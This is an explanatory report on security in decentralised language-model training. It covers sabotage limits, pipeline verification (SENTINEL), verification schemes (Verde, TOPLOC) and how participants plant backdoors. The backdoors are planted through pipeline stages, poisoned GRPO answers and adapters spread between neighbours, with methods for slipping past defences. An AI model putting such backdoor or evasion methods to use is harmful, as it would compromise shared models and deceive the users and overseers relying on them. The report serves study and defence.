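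No rule can solve the problem completely. Suppose nine participants send 0 and one sends 10. If the tenth is a saboteur, the right answer is 0. If the tenth is honest but has unusual data, such as a hospital with rare cases, the right answer is the average of all ten, which is 1. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so any rule must give the same answer. The safest answer is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 in both cases. Any other answer is further off in one of them.

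Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version. Let δ be the share of saboteurs and ζ² the average squared difference between an honest participant's gradient and the honest average. A perfectly trained model would have an average gradient of zero. For any training method there are cases in which the result satisfies

expected squared gradient ≥ c × δζ²,

where *c* is a fixed constant. The error grows with the number of saboteurs and with the disagreement among honest participants, and more training cannot remove it. When everyone's data come from the same source, the outlook is better. Yin and colleagues show that for a well-behaved class of problems the unavoidable error is then roughly

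α/√n + 1/√(nm),

where α is the share of saboteurs, *m* the number of participants and *n* the number of examples each one holds. Both terms shrink as participants get more data.

Karimireddy and colleagues describe an exception to their own result. If a model is large enough to fit everyone's data perfectly, honest participants' gradients all approach zero towards the end of training, so a saboteur's update stands out. They consider this condition realistic for modern neural networks. It seems less realistic for a language model like Covenant-72B, which was trained on far too much text to predict all of it perfectly.

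Language-model projects have a different advantage because their organisers usually choose the data. Covenant-72B's participants worked on assigned portions of a common pool, so honest updates should have been fairly similar. A group of hospitals can't assign data this way, since its purpose is to learn from records that differ and that nobody is allowed to move. The lower bound is therefore a more serious obstacle for federated learning than for strangers training a model on public text.

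### Why pipelines need a different defence

The rules above depend on several participants answering the same question. Under pipeline parallelism, a participant passes the next one the exact intermediate results, or activations, it needs for a particular batch of text. Averaging these with another machine's activations would mix unrelated passages, and outputs from layers at different depths are not comparable either, because those layers do different jobs.

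Errors also spread between layers. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) explains that false activations affect every later layer in the forward pass, then distort the gradients for the whole model in the backward pass. False gradients affect only the earlier layers. A small error may not become obvious until it has passed through several stages, and by then an honest participant appears to be the culprit.

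Large pipeline runs usually use data parallelism as well. Several participants hold copies of the same stage, process different batches and periodically average their weight updates. Robust aggregation still works for that averaging step, but it doesn't protect the traffic between stages.

### How SENTINEL works

In March 2026, Pluralis researchers published SENTINEL, a system for detecting false activations and gradients without repeating the computation that produced them. It routes all traffic between pipeline stages through trusted verifiers, which can run on ordinary processors. Dolatabadi and colleagues put the cost of a verifier at about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a machine that trains part of a four-billion-parameter model.

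Each verifier keeps a running average of what a healthy stage produces. If h_t is the average activation across all copies of the stage at step *t*, the verifier computes

m_t = 0.9 × m_(t−1) + 0.1 × h_t.

For gradients, the running average uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2. It follows the gradual changes of normal training but responds little to one odd step. Only honest machines take part at first, for 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in most experiments, so that the average has a reliable starting point. When the researchers dropped the history and compared each participant only with the group's current average, fewer than a quarter of the participants the system flagged were dishonest.

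The verifier then measures how far each participant's output lies from the running average, in four ways:

- the average absolute difference between the entries;
- the squared difference after putting both lists on a common scale;
- the share of entries with opposite signs;
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the overall spread of values along random directions.

An output counts as suspicious if it fails any of the four checks. Combining them works better than using any one alone because different kinds of tampering leave different traces.

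For each measure, the verifier takes the deviations from the last 100 steps and finds their median and interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It flags any deviation more than *k* times that range from the median, starting at *k* = 1.5. If the quartiles were 8, 10 and 12, the range would be 4 and the verifier would flag anything below 4 or above 16. It then adjusts *k* to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

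When a verifier flags a participant, it warns the verifiers downstream. They leave that batch out of their averages and mark any anomalies in it as "tainted by upstream", so that honest participants who received the false activations aren't blamed. In the backward pass, the affected participants receive the stored average gradient instead of the corrupted one. Training continues at the same pace, and the saboteur gets no sign of being detected.

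A single suspicious output normally adds one to a participant's violation count, and 100 clean steps in a row subtract one. A participant whose count reaches five is banned. A deviation of 100 times the limit leads to an immediate ban.

### How well SENTINEL works

Dolatabadi and colleagues ran most of their tests on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, divided into 16 stages with eight participants each. Two participants in each stage were dishonest, and only a quarter of the dishonest participants were active at once. Without any defence, participants who sent only zeros as activations raised the loss from 3.82 to 11.76, about what a model would get by guessing at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. With SENTINEL, the loss was 3.81, no worse than in an undisturbed run.

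The researchers measure detection with precision, the share of flagged participants who were dishonest, and recall, the share of dishonest participants the system caught. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The researchers claim F1 scores consistently above 90% in their list of contributions but above 85% in their conclusion, and the largest model scored below 85%.

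| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Loss under attack, with SENTINEL | Loss without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 type, 0.6 billion | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| Llama 4 type, 0.4 billion | 73.5% | 92.3% | 81.8% | 3.617 | 3.628 |
| DeepSeek-V3 type, 1 billion | 94.6% | 97.2% | 95.9% | 3.421 | 3.393 |
| Llama 3 type, 4 billion | 94.9% | 68.6% | 79.6% | 3.714 | 3.668 |

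All four tests used a mixture of attacks. In the run with 4 billion parameters and 176 participants, SENTINEL missed nearly a third of the saboteurs, although the final loss was only about 0.05 higher than normal. In another test, with 1.2 billion parameters and 64 participants, precision fell to 37.5% when saboteurs sent old activations in place of new ones, so most of the participants that SENTINEL flagged were honest.

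SENTINEL detected none of the participants who reversed their gradients or flipped some of the signs, probably because gradients fluctuate around zero, so a reversed one looks much like any other. Dolatabadi and colleagues stress that such attacks do limited damage, and they prove that, under simplified conditions, undetected saboteurs can shift the final result only in proportion to the detection limit. But in the worst case the loss still rose from 3.82 to 3.99, which means the typical probability that the model assigned to the correct next token fell by about 16%. This is the pipeline equivalent of what Baruch and colleagues found.

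The system withstood a saboteur who knew how it worked and kept a copy of the running average to imitate, at least in the one version the researchers tried. Coordination was a greater threat, because false alarms rose sharply when more than about 60% of the saboteurs acted at the same time.

SENTINEL also requires a good deal of trust. The organisers must run the verifiers themselves or find some way to authenticate them. They must also supply the honest machines for the opening phase and ensure that honest participants run the first and last stages. Pluralis ran those two stages itself when it trained Pluralis-8B. SENTINEL doesn't cover cheating in the averaging between copies of a stage, though the researchers showed that it can be used alongside Krum or Bulyan for that step.

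Honest participants must be a majority in every stage, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. In the main experiments, the researchers placed exactly two or three saboteurs in each stage of eight. If a quarter of all participants were dishonest and the organisers assigned them at random, each stage would have about an 11% chance of getting four or more and losing its honest majority. Across 16 stages, the chance of this happening at least once would be above 80%. Larger stages greatly reduce the risk. With 100 participants in each, a formula in the paper gives at least a 99% probability that every stage has an honest majority, as long as no more than about 30% of all participants are dishonest.

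### What researchers have tested on language models

Much of the recent work on robust aggregation still uses small models. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (2026) trains a language model with about 0.4 million parameters on the works of Shakespeare, with 3 saboteurs among 20 participants. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) uses models of up to about 1.2 billion parameters, but it only adapts an already trained model to sort news articles and questions by topic, and it runs the whole experiment on one workstation. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) extends this research to Muon, a newer method for turning gradients into weight changes.

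SENTINEL's experiments are closer to real conditions. One used 128 participants on rented cloud machines that the provider could withdraw at any time. Under attack, training broke down without SENTINEL but continued normally with it. The test with the most participants had 256 and used a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

Covenant-72B was 18 times the size of the largest model in the SENTINEL tests, and anyone could join its training run, so its defences had to work in practice. But a successful run is weak evidence that the defences can stop sabotage, because nobody knows how many participants tried it or how skilled they were. Most SENTINEL tests lasted 5,000 steps, with saboteurs active for at most 4,000 of them, whereas the Covenant-72B run lasted more than 110,000. Small, steady interference from a saboteur who stayed throughout would have had over 20 times as long to take effect.

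## How can a participant plant hidden behaviour in a shared model?

Sabotage makes a model worse, so organisers may notice it in the loss or test scores, but a backdoor barely changes either. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. It then does what the attacker trained it to do, which might be answering a dangerous request or writing insecure code. The attacker benefits when other people use the model, and so has no reason to disrupt training.

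*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that typical evaluations can miss backdoors because a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance. Even a two-word trigger, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, is one of 100 million possible pairs.

Companies that train models on their own also face this problem, since much of their training text comes from the public web. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

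In a shared run, an attacker doesn't have to get documents into a public source, because each participant controls its own part of the training. If Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens had been divided evenly among the 17 or so participants whose updates passed screening in a typical round, each would have processed about 65 billion tokens. The 250 poisoned documents contained only about 420,000. Nobody has shown that so few documents would work on a model of that size, or that their effect would survive the compression and averaging of updates. But a participant could use many more than 250, as long as its updates still passed the validator's tests.

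### Tampering with one stage of a pipeline

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that a participant in the middle of a pipeline can plant a backdoor without seeing the training data or the model's input and output text. The participant receives lists of numbers and passes on other lists of numbers.

One experiment divided Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, into four stages of four layers each and gave the attacker the second stage. The participants were fine-tuning the model, or training it further, for conversations about finance. Because the starting model was public, the attacker was able to train a private copy in advance to answer dangerous requests when a trigger was present, changing only the layers it would later control. During the joint training, it gradually blended those changes into its own stage.

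The resulting model answered 94% of unsafe prompts that contained the trigger. After the same fine-tuning without an attacker, the model answered about 20% of unsafe prompts, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training by accident. The loss on finance text was almost the same in both runs, so the organisers would have seen nothing wrong.

The attacker had to know which model the group was starting from and which layers the attacker would hold. A group that trains a public model can hardly hide which model it is using. An attacker who didn't know its layers in advance could prepare a separate change for each possible pipeline stage, but this would take more work. The experiment covers only one small model and one position in the pipeline.

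Ersoy and colleagues leave defences to future work. One candidate is SENTINEL, which compares each stage's output with a running average. Dolatabadi and colleagues designed it to catch participants who disrupt training, and it might miss a dormant backdoor. A stage with such a backdoor may produce ordinary output on ordinary text, and the running average adapts to gradual changes.

Keeping several copies of each stage might help more. In the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues, the attacker was the only participant holding its stage. With eight copies, regular averaging would shrink the attacker's change to an eighth of its size. Making the change eight times larger to compensate would make it easier for robust aggregation to filter out. But small, steady changes can get past robust aggregation when the aim is sabotage, and they may also do so when the aim is to plant hidden behaviour.

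### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

In shared reinforcement learning, as in INTELLECT-2, participants contribute written answers instead of updates. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group, which are attempts at the same problem. If r_i is the score of answer *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, the answer's "advantage" is

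A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ.

Training makes every token in an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

This method is vulnerable because it applies a single number to the whole answer. Suppose an attacker writes three of the 12 answers in a group. The attacker's answers are correct and score 1, while the honest models are still learning and their answers score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each of the attacker's answers gets an advantage of 1.73. If the scoring program checks only the final result, anything the attacker has hidden in the working is reinforced as strongly as the correct reasoning around it. Once six of the nine honest answers are also correct, the advantage falls to 0.58. The attack is therefore strongest early in training, or on problems that the honest models often get wrong.

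*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested this on models with 1.5 billion parameters. One of the four participants was malicious and tried to teach the others four kinds of unwanted behaviour. The paper also tested two defences: a check on how likely each token was and a separate model that judged each answer.

| Behaviour the attacker taught | Effect on honest models, no defence | With the token check | With the judge model |
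|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a set phrase | In almost 100% of answers | Prevented | Prevented |
| Getting one particular sum wrong | About 90% success | Not prevented | Learned at first, then unlearned |
| Loading the attacker's software library in code | In over 50% of answers | Prevented | Prevented |
| Writing needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Not prevented | Not prevented |

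The set phrase spread in only about 40 rounds of training. Most of the attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, though more slowly. Hiding the correct answers from participants didn't help, because the attacker could usually infer them from the model's own attempts.

The attack failed at very low malicious shares when everyone answered the same questions. When participants chose their own questions, the attacker wrote every answer in a group, and the false sum spread almost as well with a smaller malicious share.

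Not all of these behaviours are backdoors in the strict sense. Anyone reading the model's answers would notice a phrase that appears in all of them. The false sum is more like a backdoor, because it appears only when a particular calculation comes up. The attacker could keep the software library harmless during testing and add malicious code to it once people were using the model.

*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) showed that this kind of training can also plant a backdoor with a secret trigger. The researchers added 200 poisoned problems, about 2% of the data on average, to the centralised training of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With the trigger, the models produced harmful output in 60% to 76% of tests, compared with 9% to 25% for the original models. The backdoored models scored about the same on ordinary tasks as models trained on clean data. The attack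 used poisoned problems rather than other participants' answers, so it doesn't show that a participant in a shared run could do the same.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes centralised GRPO as essentially robust to the poisoning of human preference data, because it doesn't use any. The paper doesn't cover decentralised GRPO, where untrusted participants write the answers. The attack by Guo and colleagues shows that centralised GRPO can still be attacked through the problems it trains on, and decentralising it also exposes it to attack through the answers.

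### Filtering out poisoned answers

The token check works only if all participants have the same model. Each participant runs the answers it receives through its own copy and checks whether every token was among the model's 50 most likely at that point. An out-of-place phrase fails this test, but a wrong digit can pass because a small model might have written it. The long answers pass because the attacker used the shared model to write them.

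The judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, rejects an answer if it finds errors or irrelevant material. In a separate test, it accepted only 1.5% of answers with the false sum and 3.8% of those with the set phrase, but it also rejected about a quarter of good, honest solutions. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, accepted nearly all the honest solutions but also 37% of those with the set phrase. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models focus on the task and overlook irrelevant additions. When they had the model in training judge the answers, it ended up accepting everything, since it received no feedback on which answers were malicious.

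None of the attackers in these experiments knew about the defences. Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might write answers that manipulate the judge, much as people word prompts to get around a chatbot's safety rules. The token check has a more basic weakness, since it accepts anything the model might plausibly have written.

A stricter check would regenerate each answer and reject any that differed. Every participant would have to use the same model and publish the random seed behind each answer, and their machines would have to produce results identical to the last bit. Blagoev and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. The check would stop even the long answers if the attacker had picked them from many attempts, as long as participants couldn't choose their own seeds.

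### How a backdoor spreads between neighbours

Organisations can also fine-tune a model together without any coordinator, by exchanging their results directly with a few others. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, simulated 16 participants, each connected to three neighbours. They used two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen3-8B. To keep the exchanges small, participants left the original weights alone and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that takes up about 80 megabytes. In each of 24 rounds, a participant trained its adapter θ on its own data and then averaged it with those of its neighbours *a*, *b* and *c*:

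θ_new = (θ + θ_a + θ_b + θ_c) / 4.

A malicious neighbour supplies a quarter of the averaged adapter. In the main experiments, a single attacker trained its adapter to make the model refuse any request containing a secret trigger. The attacker ignored the adapters it received, because averaging them with its own would have diluted the backdoor.

In the test the researchers tracked round by round, the attacker's neighbours seemed normal for about ten rounds, then the backdoor spread to them quickly. By the end of training, the neighbours refused 48% to 63% of requests containing the trigger, depending on the model and data. Although they had never trained on a poisoned example, they were now passing the backdoor on in their own adapters.

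An attacker could benefit from blocking requests on a chosen subject, and the blocking is hard to spot because a well-behaved model also refuses some requests. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, found that hidden behaviour spread similarly among image classifiers. One attacker among 16 participants eventually achieved a success rate above 80% on its direct neighbours. The paper's defence reconstructs suspected triggers by adjusting an image's pixels, a method that has no equivalent in text.

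### How CHORUS tests a neighbour's adapter

Biswas and colleagues propose CHORUS, a defence in which participants test each adapter before averaging it with their own. A participant has no certified clean model to compare the adapter with, so one of the two tests uses the participant's own adapter, which was built on the same base model, as the reference.

The probe test measures how readily an adapter copies a refusal. Each participant who receives the adapter picks a random word and gives the adapter a few example requests and replies, including a refusal of a request containing that word. The participant then makes another harmless request with the same word. A clean adapter usually answers, but a backdoored one has already learned to connect a word with refusing and tends to refuse again. The word does not have to match the attacker's trigger. In one experiment that used the word "the",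 a backdoored adapter refused on 60% of prompts, compared with 6.7% for a clean one. The participants reject the adapter if most of them see refusals on more than 25% of prompts.

The movability test looks for a memorised sentence. Participants collect phrases that the adapter keeps producing when none of the examples contains a refusal. For each phrase *y*, they measure how much easier it becomes for an adapter θ to produce *y* after seeing it in an example:

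Δ(θ, y) = average of [log-probability of y with the example − log-probability of y without it].

An adapter that has never learned the phrase becomes much more likely to produce it. A backdoored adapter barely changes, because it knows the phrase already. The participant then compares its neighbour's adapter with its own:

ratio = Δ(neighbour's adapter, y) / Δ(own adapter, y).

In one case, the participant's own adapter moved by 1.07 and the attacker's by −0.08, for a ratio of −0.07. CHORUS first discards stock phrases that the participant's own adapter also predicts well, since these would make the ratio meaningless. It then rejects an adapter if the ratio for any remaining phrase is below 0.1.

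In runs with one to three attackers, the attackers' ratios were at most 0.024 and honest participants' ratios were at least 0.110. The limit of 0.1 separates the two groups but is very close to the lowest honest value. The researchers justify this limit with the same runs, so other models might need a different one.

CHORUS did almost as well as an ideal defence that was given the attacker's identity. The table shows how often the attacker's neighbours refused requests containing the trigger, averaged over three runs.

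| Model and training data | No defence | CHORUS | Ideal defence | Honest adapters CHORUS rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 48.2% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly-15k | 53.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly-15k | 60.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

A clean model also refuses a few of these requests, which accounts for most of the remaining refusals. In the first setting, each test missed 8% to 10% of the attacker's adapters when used alone, but together they missed none. The probe test works from the first round but weakens as the attacker's adapter memorises its response. The movability test needs a few rounds to collect phrases. The main drawback is that training with CHORUS took three to four times as long.

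### Attackers who know about CHORUS

Biswas and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew which words the participants would use in the probe test and trained its adapter to pass. The other participants still expelled it in round 5. When they checked it again in round 15, its probe test scores had fallen to between 0% and 17%, low enough that they would have readmitted it on that test alone, but it still failed the movability test. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single run, and the attacker had not trained against the movability test, which relies on the backdoor producing a fixed sentence.

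Both tests check only for refusals, so they aren't designed to find a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code or answer dangerous requests, like the one that Ersoy and colleagues planted. An attacker who knew about CHORUS could therefore choose a different goal instead of trying to pass the tests.

CHORUS also requires most of each participant's neighbours to be honest, so at most one of the three can be an attacker. The researchers placed their attackers to meet this condition. If three attackers took random positions among the 16 participants, each honest participant would have about an 8% chance of having two or more malicious neighbours, so this would happen to about one of the 13 honest participants on average. The risk could be much higher in an open network, where one person can join under many names.

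### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Developers often give a model further safety training before releasing it. Ersoy and colleagues did this with their backdoored model, and it still answered more than 60% of unsafe prompts that contained the trigger. When the attacker inserted the change all at once instead of gradually, the same safety training erased the backdoor.

Evidence from centralised training is also mixed. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes experiments in which backdoors with short triggers almost disappeared after one round of safety retraining, but some with longer triggers survived several rounds.

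*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers unknowingly start from a backdoored model and train it to work as a programming agent. When triggered, the backdoor made the agent send login details to the attacker. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20% on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning afterwards barely changed it. Even at 7%, an agent that met the trigger ten times would give the attacker a 52% chance of succeeding at least once, if each encounter were independent.

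An attacker can also refine a backdoor before releasing the model so that ordinary training interferes with it less. When Zhan and colleagues did this to a model with 7 billion parameters, the backdoor succeeded 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The attacker needed to know what kind of work the agent would do, but didn't need to see the developer's training data. However, this attacker controlled the entire model before release, and a participant in a shared run would have much less control.

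Further training is therefore worthwhile, but it can't guarantee that a backdoor is gone. If strangers also do the safety training together, the attacker can join that stage too.

### Whether public models contain backdoors

It is unknown whether any publicly trained decentralised model, such as Covenant-72B, contains a backdoor. Ersoy, Blagoev, Biswas and their colleagues planted backdoors or other unwanted behaviour in models they trained themselves, with at most 16 participants and about 8 billion parameters. They didn't examine models from public runs. Attackers may have had little motive so far, at least in shared reinforcement learning. In 2025, Blagoev and colleagues knew of only a few test systems of this kind, and none that paid participants.

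Good benchmark scores can't show that a shared model is free of hidden behaviour, and existing detection tools may not be able to either. Biswas and colleagues tested a tool that looks for triggers leaking into a model's ordinary output. They used an adapter that showed the hidden behaviour every time its trigger was present, but the trigger never appeared in 586,120 characters of generated text. Another tool, which examines an adapter's weights, could identify an attacker who ignored neighbours' adapters, but it missed the attacker in all 22 cases where the attacker averaged them in, as honest participants do.

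## How can anyone check work done on machines they do not control?

Organisers who can't reliably find hidden behaviour in a finished model can at least try to check the work that goes into it. Many cheats want money rather than sabotage. If a project pays for contributions, a participant can copy someone else's update and be paid for work they didn't do. A company that sells access to a model can save money by running a cheaper one than it promised. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists subtler changes, such as storing numbers less precisely, removing some of the weights or adding hidden instructions to customers' requests. Customers see only the text that comes back, and it is hard to tell from a single answer that the model is slightly worse.

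A customer can check the work by repeating it and comparing the results, but a customer with enough machines to repeat a large job would have had little reason to hire anyone. Another option is to pay three strangers to do the same job and accept the majority result. This triples the cost and fails if two of them return the same wrong result.

### Why honest machines disagree

Two machines can correctly run the same program on the same data and get different results. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors divide long sums among many small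 units, and different models of processor divide them differently.

These differences are tiny, but they can grow as each layer of a language model builds on the one before. If a difference changes a single word of an answer, everything after that word may change too. A checker can either force all machines to add in the same order, which slows them down, or accept results that are close enough, which lets a cheat alter results slightly without being caught.

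### How Verde settles a dispute

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of arithmetic operations so that different Nvidia processors produce results identical to the last bit. On an A100, a data-centre processor, RepOps added 67% to the time needed to train a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 58% to the time needed to run it. On the smaller T4, it added 374% and 218%. On a larger A100, it added 126% to the time needed to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter model and 98% to the time needed to run it.

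The overhead could be higher in practice. All these tests used 32-bit numbers, whereas developers usually train large models with faster 16-bit ones. RepOps also worked only when each participant used a single processor, and Covenant-72B's participants were expected to have at least eight.

Once honest machines always agree, a customer can give the same job to two providers and accept the answer if their results match. If the results differ, a referee with little computing power can work out who is wrong. This method, called refereed delegation, works because two computations that start from the same point and produce different results must have diverged at a particular step.

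Suppose the job is 8,000 steps of training. Each provider saves 20 evenly spaced checkpoints and sends the referee a hash of each one, a short code that changes if any digit of the checkpoint changes. The first mismatch narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The providers repeat those steps and save 20 more checkpoints, which narrows it to 20 steps, and one more round identifies a single step. Each provider has repeated

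1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 ≈ 5.3%

of the training. The referee then searches within that step for the first operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, where the providers agree on the input but not the output. It performs that one operation itself. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The customer gets the correct result as long as one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote needs most of them to be. But the providers still have to do all the work twice, and with the 67% overhead this takes 2 × 1.67 ≈ 3.3 times as much computing as ordinary training. If both providers collude to submit the same false result, no dispute arises and the customer accepts it. Arun and colleagues also warn that providers who rent machines in the same data centre could suffer the same fault.

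### How TOPLOC fingerprints a model

TOPLOC checks inference and accepts results that are close enough. It uses the activations from a model's last layer. Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 of these numbers per token, and another model given the same text would produce very different ones. Once every 32 tokens, the provider packs the 128 largest activations into a 258-byte fingerprint. Storing all the activations for those tokens would take about 262,000 bytes. Ong and colleagues chose the largest values because rounding errors affect them least.

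To check a fingerprint, a validator runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model. This is much faster than writing the answer, because a model has to write one token at a time but can read a complete text in a single pass. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at up to 100 times.

Computers store these numbers in a form of scientific notation, with an exponent for the rough size and digits for the exact value. The validator counts how many of the 128 exponents differ from its own and compares the digits of the rest. It rejects the answer if more than 38 exponents differ or if the digits are too far apart on average. Ong and colleagues found at most 28 mismatched exponents when they tested honest providers with different processors and software. They found at least 67 when the provider had secretly added instructions to the request, even if the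 instructions only told the model to praise tacos, and at least 125 when the provider used a different model. They report that the check never rejected an honest answer or accepted a dishonest one.

Some substitutions are harder to detect. A provider could save money by running a model with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, but the fingerprints differ so little that TOPLOC may detect the switch only if the provider and the validator use the same hardware and software. Slight changes to a model's weights could also go unnoticed.

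A valid fingerprint also shows only that the promised model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could have a small, cheap model write the answer, then run the promised model over it once to produce the fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this.

INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's shared reinforcement learning run, used TOPLOC with several other checks. One measured the probability the promised model gave each token. A model mostly picks tokens it gives a high probability, so an unusual number of very improbable ones suggests that a smaller model wrote the text. Another check caught participants who cut answers short to save work. A formula also assigned each participant's problems, so nobody could pick the easy ones.

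Producing the fingerprints slowed the participants' machines by about 1%, and validation usually took less than a minute because the validators examined only a random sample of the answers. A participant whose file failed validation lost its deposit and its place in the run.

The scores for programming problems were less secure. Participants ran the model's programs on their own machines and reported whether they passed the tests. The checks that Jaghouar and colleagues describe confirm that reported scores fall within an allowed range but don't rerun the programs. A participant might therefore have been able to report a pass for a program that failed.

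### Testing a provider from the outside

Customers of an ordinary online service rarely get fingerprints, but they can compare the service's answers with text from the published model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this method and found that 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models produced measurably different text from the originals. A software fault or a different setting could also cause this, so the result doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

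A provider who expects such tests can make them less effective. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) found that tests based only on text often fail to detect small changes, such as lower precision, or the substitution of a cheaper model for some requests. Tests work better when the service also returns the probability of each token, but many services don't.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware

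A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that lets others check that a computation was done correctly without repeating it or seeing its private inputs. The customer doesn't have to trust the provider's hardware or find a second provider who is honest. This is the strongest guarantee available, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. For a model with only 125 million parameters, producing a proof took more than a minute for one pass through the model and about 15 minutes for one training step.

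Proofs for larger models take longer. According to Ong and colleagues, the zkLLM system needed 986 seconds to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model and 803 seconds to check the proof. They calculate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prove. That figure assumes a separate proof for every token, and proving a single pass over the finished answer should take far less time. These measurements date from 2024, so newer systems may be faster, but they would have to be thousands of times faster to compete with Verde on cost.

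Trusted hardware slows computation much less. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor then signs a statement identifying the program, using a secret key that depends on the manufacturer. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model requests.

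The signed statement can be trusted only while the signing key stays secret. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that a device built from parts costing less than $1,000, placed between a processor and its memory, could extract signing keys from Intel processors. An attacker with those keys could forge statements for machines that had no protection, including ones with Nvidia's confidential-computing processors. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against attacks of this kind, which require physical access. A data centre can keep strangers away from its machines, but in a decentralised network the participant who would profit from a forged statement usually has the machine at home or in its own server room.

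### How Gauntlet scored contributions

Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which estimates how much each participant's update improves the model. Gauntlet does not check whether participants followed instructions, so they are free to do better than the instructions, for example by training on more data. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet's first use, in training a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

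The validator measures the loss on a small sample of text, applies one participant's update on its own, and measures the loss again. If θ is the current model, Δ the update and *D* the sample, the score is

score(Δ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D),

where L is the loss and β is a small step size. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. A damaging update gets a negative score. The step is smaller than the one used in training because a single participant's update is noisy.

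These scores vary a lot from round to round, even when a participant changes nothing, and the validator has time to test only a few participants in each round. Gauntlet therefore uses only the order of the scores. It treats each round of tests as a match between the participants and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. Because ratings carry over between rounds, one lucky or unlucky round matters less. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator tested five participants per round. At that rate, each of the 24 or so active participants in a typical Covenant-72B round would be tested about once every five rounds.

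A good score alone doesn't show that the participant did the work. All updates sit in online storage that the other participants can read, so a cheat could download someone else's update and submit it before the deadline. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own portion of the training data. The validator checks whether the update helps more on that portion than on random data, and records +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. It keeps a running average of these results, μ, and calculates

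final score = μ × rating.

Suppose an honest participant's update does better on its assigned data in 70% of tests. Its average will settle near 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A copied update was trained on someone else's portion of the data, so it should do better on the copier's portion only about half the time, which puts both its average and its final score near 0, however good the update is. Covenant-72B's portions could overlap, so accounts with similar portions may have been able to share some of their work.

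The validator also runs quick checks on a larger group of participants. It checks whether each participant's update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the participant's weights with its own to see whether the participant has fallen behind. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, each failure multiplied μ by 0.75, so five in a row would reduce μ to less than a quarter of its previous value.

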